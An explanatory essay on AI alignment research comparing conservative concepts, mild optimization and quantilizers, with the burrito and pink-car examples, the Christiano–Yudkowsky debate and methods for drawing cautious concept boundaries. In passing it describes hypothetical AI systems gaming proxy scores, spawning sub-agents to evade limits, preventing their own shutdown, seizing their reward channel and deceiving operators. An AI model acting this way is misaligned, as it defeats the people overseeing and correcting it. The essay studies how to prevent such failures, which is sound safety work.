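# Conservative Concepts, Mild Optimization and Quantilizers: How They Relate

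## The problem both proposals address

Conservative concepts and quantilizers are two proposals from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their users intend. A conservative concept is a deliberately narrow reading of a goal, under which the system counts a result as a success only if it closely resembles the examples people have shown it. A quantilizer is a system that picks at random from the better actions in some trusted range, usually the actions a human might take, instead of looking for the single best one. It is the best-developed of a wider family of ideas called mild optimization. Both proposals come from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and two 2016 documents from that circle list conservative concepts and mild optimization side by side.

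Both proposals are intended for a Task AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle roughly the whole range of problems people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a Task AGI as a general AI that carries out limited jobs set by its users and does not pursue open-ended goals of its own. Each job can be finished with a bounded amount of effort and material. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which acts on its own over the long run. A genie can stop and ask what its users meant, and they only have to explain one job to it, which should be easier than explaining everything people care about. Arbital's guess is that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

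Arbital was a reference site planned as a successor to Wikipedia. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote much of its material on alignment. The project ended in 2017, and the forum LessWrong has since taken over its public pages (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*).

### The burrito task

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a Task AGI that is shown five burritos and five things that are not burritos, then asked to make a sixth burrito. The result has to be an actual burrito, not just something that looks like one, and it has to be safe for a person to eat. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives a version with twenty burritos, where the system must make the twenty-first.

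A learning program given ten labelled objects has to find a rule that separates the burritos from everything else, and many rules do. The usual choice is the simplest. In an example from Arbital, someone answers yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. The rule "all odd numbers" fits these answers and is very simple, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which have little else in common with 3 or 19.

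None of the five non-burritos was a burrito containing botulinum toxin, so a clause forbidding poison would make the rule longer without sorting the ten objects any better. The simplest rule therefore omits it. If the user adds a botulinum burrito to the negative examples, the program may learn to avoid botulinum but still allow ricin. If the user also adds a ricin burrito, a burrito laced with radioactive iodine-131 still passes. Protection through negative examples depends on someone thinking of every way a burrito can kill a person.

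A loose rule is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous when something searches through everything the rule permits. A human cook told only to make "mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, in a wrap" would very likely still produce lunch, because nearly everything human cooks would make from that instruction is edible.

### Why a maximizer ends at an edge case

A proxy score is the imperfect measure of success that designers give an agent, and a maximizer is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected proxy score. In the burrito task, the proxy score could be the learned rule's confidence that an object is a burrito. A hidden cost is harm that the proxy score leaves out, such as poison. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work on quantilizers, describes an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market but whose score doesn't include the hidden cost of crashing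 the market in the process.

In a discussion under the Arbital list, Yudkowsky imagines a training set in which the burritos are fresh and some of the non-burritos are stale. A maximizer would remove every trace of staleness and might go on to make a burrito fresher than any that people have eaten. If it used a toxic preservative to do this, the score would not penalize it. The result is an edge case, which formally satisfies the stated goal but is unlike what the user had in mind.

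In the older example, which Arbital's *Edge instantiation* retells, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested promoting human happiness by giving AI the goal of making humans smile, which it could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. More faces fit if each one is smaller, so the plan with the most faces also has the smallest ones. Maximizing produces odd results systematically, rather than now and then as ambiguity alone would, because the highest score tends to lie where some quantity left out of the goal is at its limit.

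The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in a remark that Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, quote when they introduce conservative concepts. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables, Russell wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". (Their paper, the 2016 agenda for short, lays out eight research topics for MIRI.)

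One can prove a version of this in a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Neth uses in the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*. The model treats a state of the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Raising any feature uses resources, which are limited. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy score depends on only some of them and increases when any of those rises. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature down to its lowest value, because if one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts.

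Neth's worked example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and a true value of $x + y$. The best possible state has both features near 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A maximizer whose score includes only $x$ ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, which is much worse than a starting state with both features at 3 but slightly better than one with both at 2. The omitted feature always falls to its minimum in this model, but whether the world ends up worse off depends on where it started. Neth therefore adds the condition that the present state is better than any state with the omitted feature at its lowest. Food safety easily meets this condition, since having no burrito is better than having a lethal one.

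In the burrito example, the shakier premise is that safety requires a tradeoff. If safe ingredients are also the cheapest and score just as well, nothing pushes a maximizer toward poison. But the user can't know in advance that every feature the score omits is free of such a tradeoff.

Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who proposed quantilizers, looked at the same problem statistically in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016). The number of paperclips a factory makes tends to go up with how useful the factory is to its owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number of them is likely to be quite bad for its owner. A measure can track the goal well over the ordinary range and stop tracking it at the very high values a maximizer seeks.

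Even weak systems do a little of this. A commenter under Yudkowsky's list relayed a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot that had learned to recognize when a block was in a slot and then had to put it there. The robot held the block where it looked slotted to the cameras, though the slot was some distance away. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem.

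Yudkowsky hypothesizes that repairs of this kind stop working as systems get stronger. The support for this on Arbital is a thought experiment about filling a cauldron. An agent whose score rises with the amount of water floods the workshop. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to move it. If it gets full marks for at least four buckets of water and no extra credit for more, it still builds other agents, to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

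### Restricting the goal and restricting the search

An AI will serve a poisoned burrito only if the burrito satisfies its goal and its search selects that burrito. Designers can work on either the goal or the search.

Work on the goal changes the concept's extension, the set of things that count as its instances. The most ambitious approach is to write everything people care about into the goal, so that it overlooks no harm. Using a conservative concept also changes the goal, but takes much less work. A conservative concept is a fairly simple one that fits the training examples and includes as few other things as possible. In the number game, "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative than "all odd numbers", and "all primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative still, though slightly more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it is a bare list, so it isn't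 simple. A concept that narrow would also be useless, since a system that accepted only the five exact burritos it had seen could never make a sixth.

This approach is attractive because the user no longer has to list the poisons. The five good burritos contain none, so a concept that stays close to them may also exclude botulinum, ricin and iodine-131. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues want a system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects to make a fairly average screwdriver, even though an extremely tiny one might be cheaper.

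Mild optimization leaves the goal as it is and changes the search. The AI pursues the goal well enough and then stops, without searching for the best possible score. In the example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI that has to paint one car pink does so and stops, while a maximizer might cover galaxies in pink cars to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The poisoned burrito may still count as a success for a mild optimizer, but the hope is that it never searches far enough to find it.

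Satisficing, or accepting any plan above some threshold, is the obvious way to be mild, but it is too permissive. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must have a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the threshold. So would building a second AI that maximizes paperclip production.

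A quantilizer avoids the threshold. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, called the base distribution and written γ. For the burrito task, γ could be how likely a human cook is to take each action, with nearly all the probability on actions like warming tortillas and frying beans. The quantilizer ranks actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left, in proportion to γ. With q at 1%, it samples from the best-scoring hundredth of what human cooks do.

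A quantilizer limits the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an action is under the agent's policy than under the base distribution. The ratio is at most 1/q, or 100 when q is 1%. If a human cook would poison the burrito one time in a million, the quantilizer does it at most one time in ten thousand, however well poison scores, and its expected hidden harm is at most 100 times the human cook's. A maximizer has no such limit and may take with certainty an action that no human would think of.

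Quantilization is one formal proposal for mild optimization, but there are other approaches. The 2016 agenda also discusses early stopping, where engineers halt a learning algorithm before it fits its training data too closely, and the limits that game designers place on how far ahead a computer opponent may search. Neth describes another approach, "chill optimization", which means maximizing a proxy for as long as things seem to be getting better overall, stopping when they get worse, and looking for a better proxy. This approach doesn't need a base distribution, but it does need someone to notice the decline in time.

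Quantilizers also match the original wish only loosely. Their definition doesn't include stopping, so a quantilizer paints one car and quits only if the better actions in γ do that. Arbital calls quantilizing a "weird idea" that may be a step forward but is probably not exactly what anyone wants. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

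The distinction between goal and search is also less clear in one place, because Arbital's page on conservative concepts pairs them with conservative planning, which restricts how the system pursues the goal rather than what the goal is. A conservative planner prefers plans whose steps resemble previously approved or commonly observed ways of reaching the goal. For example, it buys ingredients at a shop and cooks them rather than assembling a burrito with nanomachines. This looks much like a quantilizer's preference for actions that humans take.

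Either restriction might appear sufficient on its own. If the concept admits only edible burritos, the system can safely search without limit. If the system stays among the things human cooks do, an imprecise concept should rarely hurt anyone. This raises the questions of whether either restriction makes the other redundant, where each fails when used alone, and why *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) lists both.

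## What the 2016 design documents say about using both

The earlier document is Yudkowsky's list of open subproblems for a Task AGI, which he posted on Arbital on 15 March 2016 and last updated a month later. MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on Task AGI, and Yudkowsky collected problems that he thought might be ready for it. He presents them as parts of the larger problem of designing and training an AGI that people can trust to "just paint the damn cars pink". Conservatism is the first item and mild optimization is the fourth.

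### What each item on the list secures

An AGI told to paint every car on Earth pink could go wrong in several ways. It might fill all the space it can reach with tiny pink cars. It might paint everything pink to be sure of covering anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint, which is cheaper and looks pink under the right light. Or it might use self-replicating nanotechnology that carries on after the last car is painted.

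Yudkowsky's list gives five requirements for a safe version:

- The AI has to have the right goal in the first place. A user who holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this" has only given the AI an array of pixels, and more pink pixels might seem to be what the user wants.
- It has to respect the word "just".
- It must not shoot or run over people who are in the way, or use poisonous paint because it costs less.
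- It needs an abort button that also stops any nanomachines it has released.
- It should not improve itself or take control of resources beyond what the job needs, and it should ask before developing new technology.

Yudkowsky doesn't match his subproblems to these requirements, but his examples make most of the matching fairly clear.

Conservatism keeps the AI to the ordinary meanings of "cars" and "pink". An AI that learned a conservative concept from ordinary pink cars would not count a molecule-sized car or a white car under a pink lamp. It might also reject a car with poisonous paint, for the same reason that it might reject a poisoned burrito, if its concept covers what the paint is made of. Yudkowsky's own example is smiling faces, where a conservative boundary might limit the AI to smiles on human heads, though he adds that this doesn't necessarily solve everything.

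The safe impact measure protects everything other than the cars. An AI with such a measure avoids large effects of any kind. The hope is that "big impact" is a simpler idea to learn than "bad impact". The measure would penalize the runaway nanotechnology. It would also help with the abort button, because Yudkowsky defines an abortable plan as one the AI can quickly turn into a low-impact plan at any time. He warns that a badly designed measure could lead an AI to freeze everything within reach, or to alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new color of their car.

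The item on ambiguous inductions covers examples that fit more than one simple interpretation. Suppose every photograph of a camouflaged tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an empty forest on a cloudy one. The user may have meant "tanks", but "sunny days" and "bright pixels" sort the pictures equally well, and "bright pixels" is the simplest of the three. The AI should notice the ambiguity and ask the user what they meant. In the car task, it might ask whether "pink" refers to the paint or to how the car looks.

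With mild optimization, the AI "just" does the job, meaning that it stops once it has done the job well enough. Yudkowsky requires that the AI not try so hard that it finds every loophole in the definition of low impact. He also requires that it be reflectively stable, which here means that it doesn't approve of rewriting itself to optimize harder or of building another AI that does.

A fifth item, "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", returns to the first requirement. One user shows strawberries and other objects to the AI while a second user presses a button for each strawberry. The AI should learn to supply strawberries, but the goal of getting the button pressed would fit the same training data.

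The first condition on mild optimization connects mildness with low impact, and is the clearest link between two items on the list. Yudkowsky writes nothing similar about loopholes in a conservative concept. His notes for a longer list do combine conservatism with labelled data and questions to the user, but not with mildness. He asks what an AI could learn to identify this way, and what important acts such combinations would make possible.

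The list alone is therefore weak evidence that Yudkowsky wanted both safeguards in one machine. Researchers can study each problem separately, and he suggests doing so with existing learning programs, toy models or mathematical analysis. The parent page on Arbital, about Task AGI in general, is slightly better evidence, because it names low impact, mild optimization and conservatism in a single sentence as subtopics of making a safe genie. But a problem can have three subtopics without needing all three solutions. Arbital's page on edge instantiation is some evidence against his wanting both, because it recommends "at least one" of a few escape routes: a goal that covers everything people value, limited optimization, or low impact. The page doesn't list conservatism, although it allows for some other escape route.

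### The agenda and its conclusion

Taylor and colleagues organize the 2016 agenda around two kinds of work, whose names come from an earlier MIRI agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Value specification means turning what people intend into an objective. Error tolerance means designing systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even if the objective is somewhat wrong. Anyone working on error tolerance expects value specification to fall short, so the agenda already favors some redundancy.

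Conservative concepts look like value specification, and mild optimization looks like error tolerance. Taylor and colleagues don't sort the two that way, which would have given a direct reason for pairing them. They write only that some of their topics focus on one kind of work, some on the other and some on both, and that the line between the two can blur. The table lists the eight topics and the benefit the agenda's conclusion gives for each.

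| Section | Topic | Aim | Benefit named in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training data doesn't settle a case, and ask | People can safely oversee the system |
| 2.2 | Robust human imitation | Imitate people doing complex, difficult tasks | Same as 2.1 |
| 2.3 | Informed oversight | Act in ways that an overseer can assess accurately | Same as 2.1 |
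| 2.4 | Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue goals about the world, rather than about sensor readings | The system pursues what people actually care about |
| 2.5 | Conservative concepts | Learn useful concepts that exclude edge cases | The system can "fail gracefully" |
| 2.6 | Impact measures | Reach the goal with few side effects | Same as 2.5 |
| 2.7 | Mild optimization | Stop when the goal is pretty well achieved | Same as 2.5 |
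| 2.8 | Averting instrumental incentives | Remove default incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources | The system lacks those incentives |

Sections 2.5 and 2.7 refer to other topics, but not to each other. Section 2.5 refers to 2.1 because one could define a conservative concept as everything the system considers unambiguously positive. It also refers to 2.4, in a footnote about objects the system has only partly observed.

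Section 2.7 opens with three systems that try too hard. One makes as many paperclips as is physically possible, and another uses every resource it has to make sure that it made 1,000. The third has an impact measure and does everything it can to keep bystanders from noticing it as it works. So here, too, the idea closest to mild optimization is low impact. The section then refers to 2.8, because mildness would be much easier to arrange in a system that doesn't modify itself or hand its computation to other machines. Engineers could adjust such a system's capabilities until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more. Taylor and colleagues take the choice of base distribution to be the main difficulty with quantilizers, and their discussion of quantilizers doesn't bring in conservative concepts either.

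The 2016 design documents also propose separate research for the two topics, which two teams could carry out independently. For mild optimization, they suggest building games like old Atari games, with glitches that a clever sequence of moves could exploit, and then looking for methods that score well without using the glitches. The score stays flawed throughout, and only the optimizer changes. For conservative concepts, the suggestions all concern how a system learns and represents the concept.

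In the conclusion, Taylor and colleagues write that progress on topics 5, 6 and 7 would help designers build very capable systems that "fail gracefully" and that people can test and change while they are running. They don't define failing gracefully, but the context suggests it means that a mistake in the goal would do limited damage and people could still correct it. They add that a "conservative, low-impact, mildly-optimizing" superintelligence would be much easier to use safely than one that tries literally to maximize an objective.

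That last sentence is the strongest evidence in either document that the authors had both safeguards in mind for one system. But it compares the full combination with a system that has none of the three properties. Taylor and colleagues don't compare it with a system that is low-impact and mild but has an ordinary learned concept, which would be needed to learn whether conservatism adds anything to mildness. They also begin the conclusion by writing that a better understanding of any one of the eight areas would help. This is consistent with the safeguards reinforcing each other, but equally consistent with the idea that each is useful alone and the best one might be enough.

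Taylor gave a clearer reason for keeping both in a 2016 EA Global talk, which MIRI published in written form as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She matched the eight research topics to six problems. She assigned only conservative concepts to the problem of edge cases, such as an object that is technically a sandwich but is extremely small or toxic. She put mild optimization under negative side effects, along with impact measures and averting instrumental incentives.

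In Taylor's example of a side effect, a robot has a 99.9% chance of success if it simply walks over and makes a sandwich. It could raise that chance to 99.9999% by preventing anybody from switching it off. A mildly optimizing robot would accept 99.9%. A narrower concept of "sandwich" would not prevent the interference, because the sandwich is good in both cases. A robot could also make a toxic sandwich without interfering with anybody. On Taylor's account the two safeguards deal with different failures, which is a good reason to list both even if neither backs up the other.

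Her separation is a little too strict, though. One failure on Yudkowsky's list, the universe full of tiny pink cars, is both an edge case and a result of optimizing too hard, so either safeguard might prevent it. In cases like that, a designer needs another reason to install both.

### The argument from layered safeguards

The fullest argument for combining safeguards is on Arbital's page about mild optimization, which calls mildness complementary to low impact and to "taskiness", meaning that the AI has a limited goal it can finish. The page treats each property alone and finds a way for it to fail:

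- An AI that is merely low-impact tries to push its impact all the way down to zero. If the impact measure has even a subtle flaw, this pressure will tend to break it.
- An AI that is merely mild may come across a solution that takes little effort and still turns galaxies into pink cars.
- An AI that merely has a limited goal may go to tremendous lengths to bring its probability of success close to 1.

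An AI with all three properties seems much more likely to paint the car and stop. This argument doesn't mention conservatism.

The general rule behind it comes from computer security. Designers should try to make each part safe on its own, then assume that it might contain a flaw and design the rest of the system to be safe anyway. They should still repair every flaw they know of, and they should not plan to use the fallback. For example, a team that knows its burrito concept includes poisonous burritos should fix the concept rather than rely on mild optimization to prevent harm.

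Arbital's *AI safety mindset* illustrates the rule with a programmer who keeps a password on a computer inside a fortress. Standard practice is to store only a hash, a scrambled version from which the password is hard to recover. The programmer objects that nobody can get into the room. A security expert would hash the password anyway, because the programmer may be wrong about the room or about what an attacker can do from outside it.

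One can apply the rule to conservative concepts and mild optimization in five steps:

1. A conservative concept may still include something harmful. Arbital's page on conservatism concedes that a simple and narrow concept could contain dangerous instances, and that strong optimization might find them.
2. Whether the harm occurs depends partly on the search, and a system that settles for a good ordinary result is less likely than a maximizer to arrive at the harmful instance. Mild optimization is thus a fallback for a flawed concept.
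3. A mild optimizer can also go wrong. On the edge instantiation page, Arbital grants that limited optimization would still leave ambiguity as a severe problem. A system may avoid every extreme and still choose something that fits the instruction but isn't what the user meant.
4. A narrower concept leaves fewer such results to choose from, so conservatism is a fallback for an imperfect mild optimizer.
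5. Designers can't be certain that either safeguard is free of flaws, so they should build both.

The first and third steps come directly from Arbital. The second has indirect support, since the page on mild optimization suggests that mildness could take some pressure off "other parts of the system", which surely include a goal concept. The fourth and fifth are reasonable inferences, but neither the list nor the agenda contains them.

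Arbital's page on conservatism offers two ways to guard against loopholes in a conservative concept. The AI could refer unusual steps or results to the user, or designers could define conservatism so that an object counts as exceptional if it is the only one in the concept with some special property that the optimizer selects for. The page omits an obvious third option, which is to optimize less hard. This was probably an oversight, since nothing on the page argues against mildness. The page does describe conservatism as "one component among others" for aligning a Task AGI, and it proposes conservative planning as a backup for a faulty impact measure. Conservatism and mildness are therefore both explicitly connected to low impact, but readers have to infer the connection between the two.

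The rule of layered safeguards is only weak support by itself for combining conservative concepts with mild optimization, because it supports adding almost any safeguard. It applies equally well to combining an impact measure with mild optimization, and it doesn't help us judge which second safeguard is worth adding.

How much a second layer adds also depends on whether the two fail in the same situations. Suppose each safeguard alone would let through one in 100 dangerous plans. If their failures are unrelated, the two together would let through one in 10,000. But if the same unrepresentative set of burritos shaped both the concept and the base distribution, the two may mostly fail on the same plans, and the combined rate could stay close to one in 100. Neither document estimates how much the failures would overlap.

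Extra parts can even do damage. Arbital warns that complicated safety schemes are less likely to work, and gives the German Enigma cipher machine as an example. In 1926 its makers added a reflector, which seemed to strengthen the cipher by sending every letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. The reflector also meant that the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful. Anyone arguing for two safeguards therefore has to show how they work together.

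### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Taylor and colleagues thank for many of the agenda's initial ideas, doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. In an Arbital comment the day after Yudkowsky posted his list, Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should hold a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, and then make the thing that is most likely to be a burrito. A maximizer with a single learned rule would instead make the most burrito-like thing.

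An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose the learner gives 80% probability to the rule that a burrito is any filled wrap that isn't stale, and 20% to a stricter rule that the wrap also can't be fresher than food ordinarily gets. A normal fresh burrito satisfies both rules, so the learner is 100% sure it is a burrito. A burrito full of toxic preservative satisfies only the first rule, so the learner is 80% sure. The AI therefore makes the normal burrito without needing to be given a conservative concept.

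Yudkowsky replied that the most probable burrito might still be an edge case, that is, that the mixture of hypotheses could have "a nonconservative maximum". In the invented example, this happens if the learner's hypotheses don't include the stricter rule, so both burritos pass. If the learner is also unsure exactly where staleness begins, the preserved burrito gets a higher probability because it lies further from any possible cutoff. Uncertainty about the boundary now pushes the AI toward the extreme. Yudkowsky also worried that the AI might model how people classify burritos and then produce a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is a burrito.

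He also conceded that an AI that imagines enough of what the user could have meant, and tries to fit all of those hypotheses well, may in effect be implementing conservatism. Even simply maximizing probability under the mixture might have this effect in practice. He still claimed that for systems not far above human level, building conservatism in directly might be easier to engineer.

On this first point, Yudkowsky shows that Christiano's method isn't guaranteed to be safe, and Christiano shows that it may be safe if the learner considers the right alternatives. Neither gives evidence about how often a real learner would consider those alternatives.

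In a second comment three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, designers hope that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about that. In the second, they define a burrito as whatever a certain judge, a process they can actually run, would accept given enough time, and the AI earns reward by making things the judge accepts. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a capable learner can earn a high reward by learning it and making only definite burritos, so designers don't have to build in the caution themselves.

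Yudkowsky answered that he didn't understand this, and asked whether Christiano was assuming a perfect judge. An AI might take control of the channel that delivers its reward, or use a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. He thought it much simpler to generalize cautiously from sample burritos than to define an ideal test covering every poison that people could detect with enough computing power.

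This reply points out a real gap in Christiano's argument, which shows that the learner has a safe way to earn a high reward but doesn't rule out unsafe ways. If the judge gives full marks to a burrito with an unknown poison, training gives the learner no reason to avoid that burrito.

Christiano replied that the difficulty of building the judge depends on how powerful it has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought it probably only has to be modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. That would be practical, because designers could run the judge on about 1% of cases. Even if the judge used 50 times the maker's resources, it would then increase total resource use by only about half. It could also examine each step of a plan before the AI takes it, and inspect the AI's computation and how training produced it. Even so, Christiano called this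 the biggest open problem for his approach. He had given good reason to hope for a reliable judge, and if someone built one, conservative concepts would need little separate work.

In another comment, Christiano asked whether the only advantage of conservative concepts was that they might be easier than teaching an AI to imitate how people make burritos, or to imitate the burritos themselves. He thought it more natural to try to make imitation effective first, and expected a conservative agent to be at a significant disadvantage against one without the restriction. A good imitator of human burrito-making is very close to what a quantilizer needs as its base distribution, so the approach he preferred to conservative concepts would supply a main part of a quantilizer.

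Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement over details reflected a broader one. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano proposed turning almost all of Yudkowsky's problems into learning problems and then finding out by experiment which ones are hard. He pointed out that hand-coded solutions have a poor record against learned ones. Yudkowsky mainly feared that they couldn't test which of them was right before the stage where a mistake would be fatal. A toy system might appear to learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems were just like its training problems. But he was "not against trying both approaches in parallel".

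Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano mentioned mild optimization in the burrito exchange, but it would weaken Yudkowsky's objection somewhat. His objection concerns the single most probable burrito, and a mild optimizer might instead pick at random among many ordinary burritos that are all very likely to be real ones. Christiano's objection is only to researching conservative concepts as a separate topic. If he is right, a good learner acquires a cautious concept of a burrito without special help, so the finished system would still have one.

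## How a conservative concept is drawn and how it fails under strong optimization

Something has to determine how far a concept extends beyond its examples, whether the learner arrives at a cautious concept by itself, as Christiano hoped, or engineers build the caution in. Arbital's number game is a small example. "All odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and the list 3, 5, 13 and 19 all fit the user's seven answers, so those answers aren't enough to choose between the rules. The rules differ in length and in how many other numbers they include.

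The forum post *Open-Category Classification* proposes penalizing a classifier both for the complexity of a concept, as machine learning already does, and for the share of all possible inputs that the concept covers. The table applies this to the number game with invented penalties. A rule's penalty is 1 unit for the word "odd", 2 for "prime" and 2 for each particular number it mentions, plus w units for every number from 1 to 100 that it accepts. The rule with the lowest total is chosen.

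| Rule | Cost of stating it | Numbers accepted | Total at w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.6 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 1 | 50 | 1 | 13.5 | 31 | 51 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7.25 | 10.4 | 14 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7.75 | 10.2 | 13 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10.4 | 12 |

With no penalty for width, "all odd numbers" scores best. As the penalty weight w rises, the best-scoring concept becomes the odd numbers from 3 to 19, which excludes 1 and everything above 19. Next it becomes the primes in that range, which excludes 9 and 15. Finally it becomes the list of examples itself, and the system can no longer offer any new numbers.

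The user's answers don't determine w, so somebody has to pick it. The learner chooses the primes only when w is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and it would never choose them if the word "prime" counted as 4 units. The result therefore depends on the choice of w and on the language in which the learner states its rules.

The screwdriver example from Taylor and colleagues involves the same tradeoff. The simplest concept includes the tiny screwdrivers. The smallest covers only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, and the system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it can't make a screwdriver. A concept that only lists the examples is easier to avoid here than in the number game. Unlike a rule, a list grows with every example, so even a light penalty for complexity will exclude a list of 10,000 detailed scans.

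### Methods for drawing the boundary

The most obvious method is to punish a classifier heavily for false positives, that is, for accepting things it should reject. A commenter under Arbital's page wrote this as

$$\text{loss} = 100(1-\lambda)\,FP + (1-\lambda)\,FN + \lambda R,$$

where FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, R is a penalty for complexity, and λ sets how much simplicity counts.

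But engineers can only measure the false positive rate on labelled examples. "All odd numbers" accepts none of the three numbers that the user rejected, so its measured rate is zero, and multiplying that by 100 changes nothing. The formula picks the same loose rule however heavy the penalty is. Yudkowsky objected to this description of conservatism in the comments, arguing that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives and that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the user doesn't know about.

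Engineers can supply the missing negatives by searching for objects that fool the classifier, labelling them correctly and retraining it. Taylor and colleagues point out that people may struggle to label such weird objects, and that a retrained neural network will still be fooled by others.

A penalty on a concept's width does apply to objects that nobody has labelled, but engineers then have to measure the width. A program can go through all the numbers up to 100 but not every possible image, and a random sample of images would be little help in finding where a concept of "cat" ends. *Open-Category Classification* suggests compressing images into a smaller set of features and measuring the concept there, but the result then depends on what the compression keeps.

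*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes another method, in which a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is correct. If all the hypotheses that still fit the data give the same answer for a new case, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the true label and discards every hypothesis that got the case wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so without noise in the labels, a learner that starts with ten hypotheses outputs it at most nine times.

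Suppose the learner starts with three hypotheses: all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, and primes from 3 to 19. All three accept 7 and reject 8, so the learner classifies both without help. They disagree about 9, so it asks the user. If the user says no, only the primes remain. If the user says yes, that rules out the primes, and asking about 21 decides between the other two. Before asking anything, the learner accepts exactly the seven primes from 3 to 19. Nobody had to choose w to get this narrow concept, but someone did choose the hypotheses.

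Christiano's burrito maker would also consider many hypotheses, but would choose the object most likely to be a burrito. Requiring all the hypotheses to agree is stricter. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) proves that a learner with this requirement never answers wrongly if its set of hypotheses includes the true rule, even when an adversary picks the test cases. No other method with this guarantee can answer more cases from the same hypotheses.

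The system was tested on GeoQuery, a standard dataset of questions that a program has to translate into logical formulas. A learner that has seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" can work out "area of Ohio" by adding and subtracting them. Every answer the system gave was correct, even though the data violated some of the model's assumptions. But it recovered only 59% of the full formulas and declined to answer the rest.

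The proof doesn't apply if the true rule is missing from the set. Suppose the user wants primes but considers any number with a 7 in it unlucky. All three hypotheses accept 7 and 17, so the learner accepts them without asking. In the same way, a learner whose hypotheses all ignore radiation will confidently accept a radioactive burrito. Designers can add hypotheses, but each addition can only shrink the set of cases on which all of them agree. Similarly, when Khani and colleagues allowed for mistakes in the labels, more rules fit the data and the learner refused more often.

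Some concepts also require far too many questions. Suppose a rule requires an unknown subset of n yes-or-no features to all be present. Li and colleagues note that the learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ refusals, which is about a million for 40 features. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes on the same problem. Guessing seems worthwhile for burritos, since the only mistakes are throwing away good ones.

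*Beyond Perturbations*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, gives guarantees for a classifier that abstains on some cases, even if the test cases have nothing in common with the training cases. The learner needs the unlabelled test cases in advance, and the set of rules it chooses from can't be too flexible.

A generative model represents a concept as a probability distribution instead of a yes-or-no boundary. Jessica Taylor, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, imagines a nanofactory that can print a burrito atom by atom. The system studies scans of real burritos, learns a probability distribution b over possible burritos, and prints a random draw from b. If b matches the distribution of real burritos, the result should be about as safe as an ordinary burrito.

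The trouble begins when the factory can't print everything. The designers might tell it to draw from b but keep only printable burritos. If the only printable ones contain hostile nanobots, the factory will certainly print one of those, however improbable it was under b. Taylor therefore measures how far the new distribution f departs from b, in "bits of unnaturalness":

$$U = \max_x \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_f[c] \le 2^U\, \mathbb{E}_b[c],$$

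where c is any cost that is never negative. If the factory can print one natural burrito in 1,000, U is about 10 bits, and the expected harm is at most 1,000 times that of a natural burrito. The quantity $2^U$ is the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer limits to 1/q, so Taylor applies the same kind of limit here to objects instead of actions.

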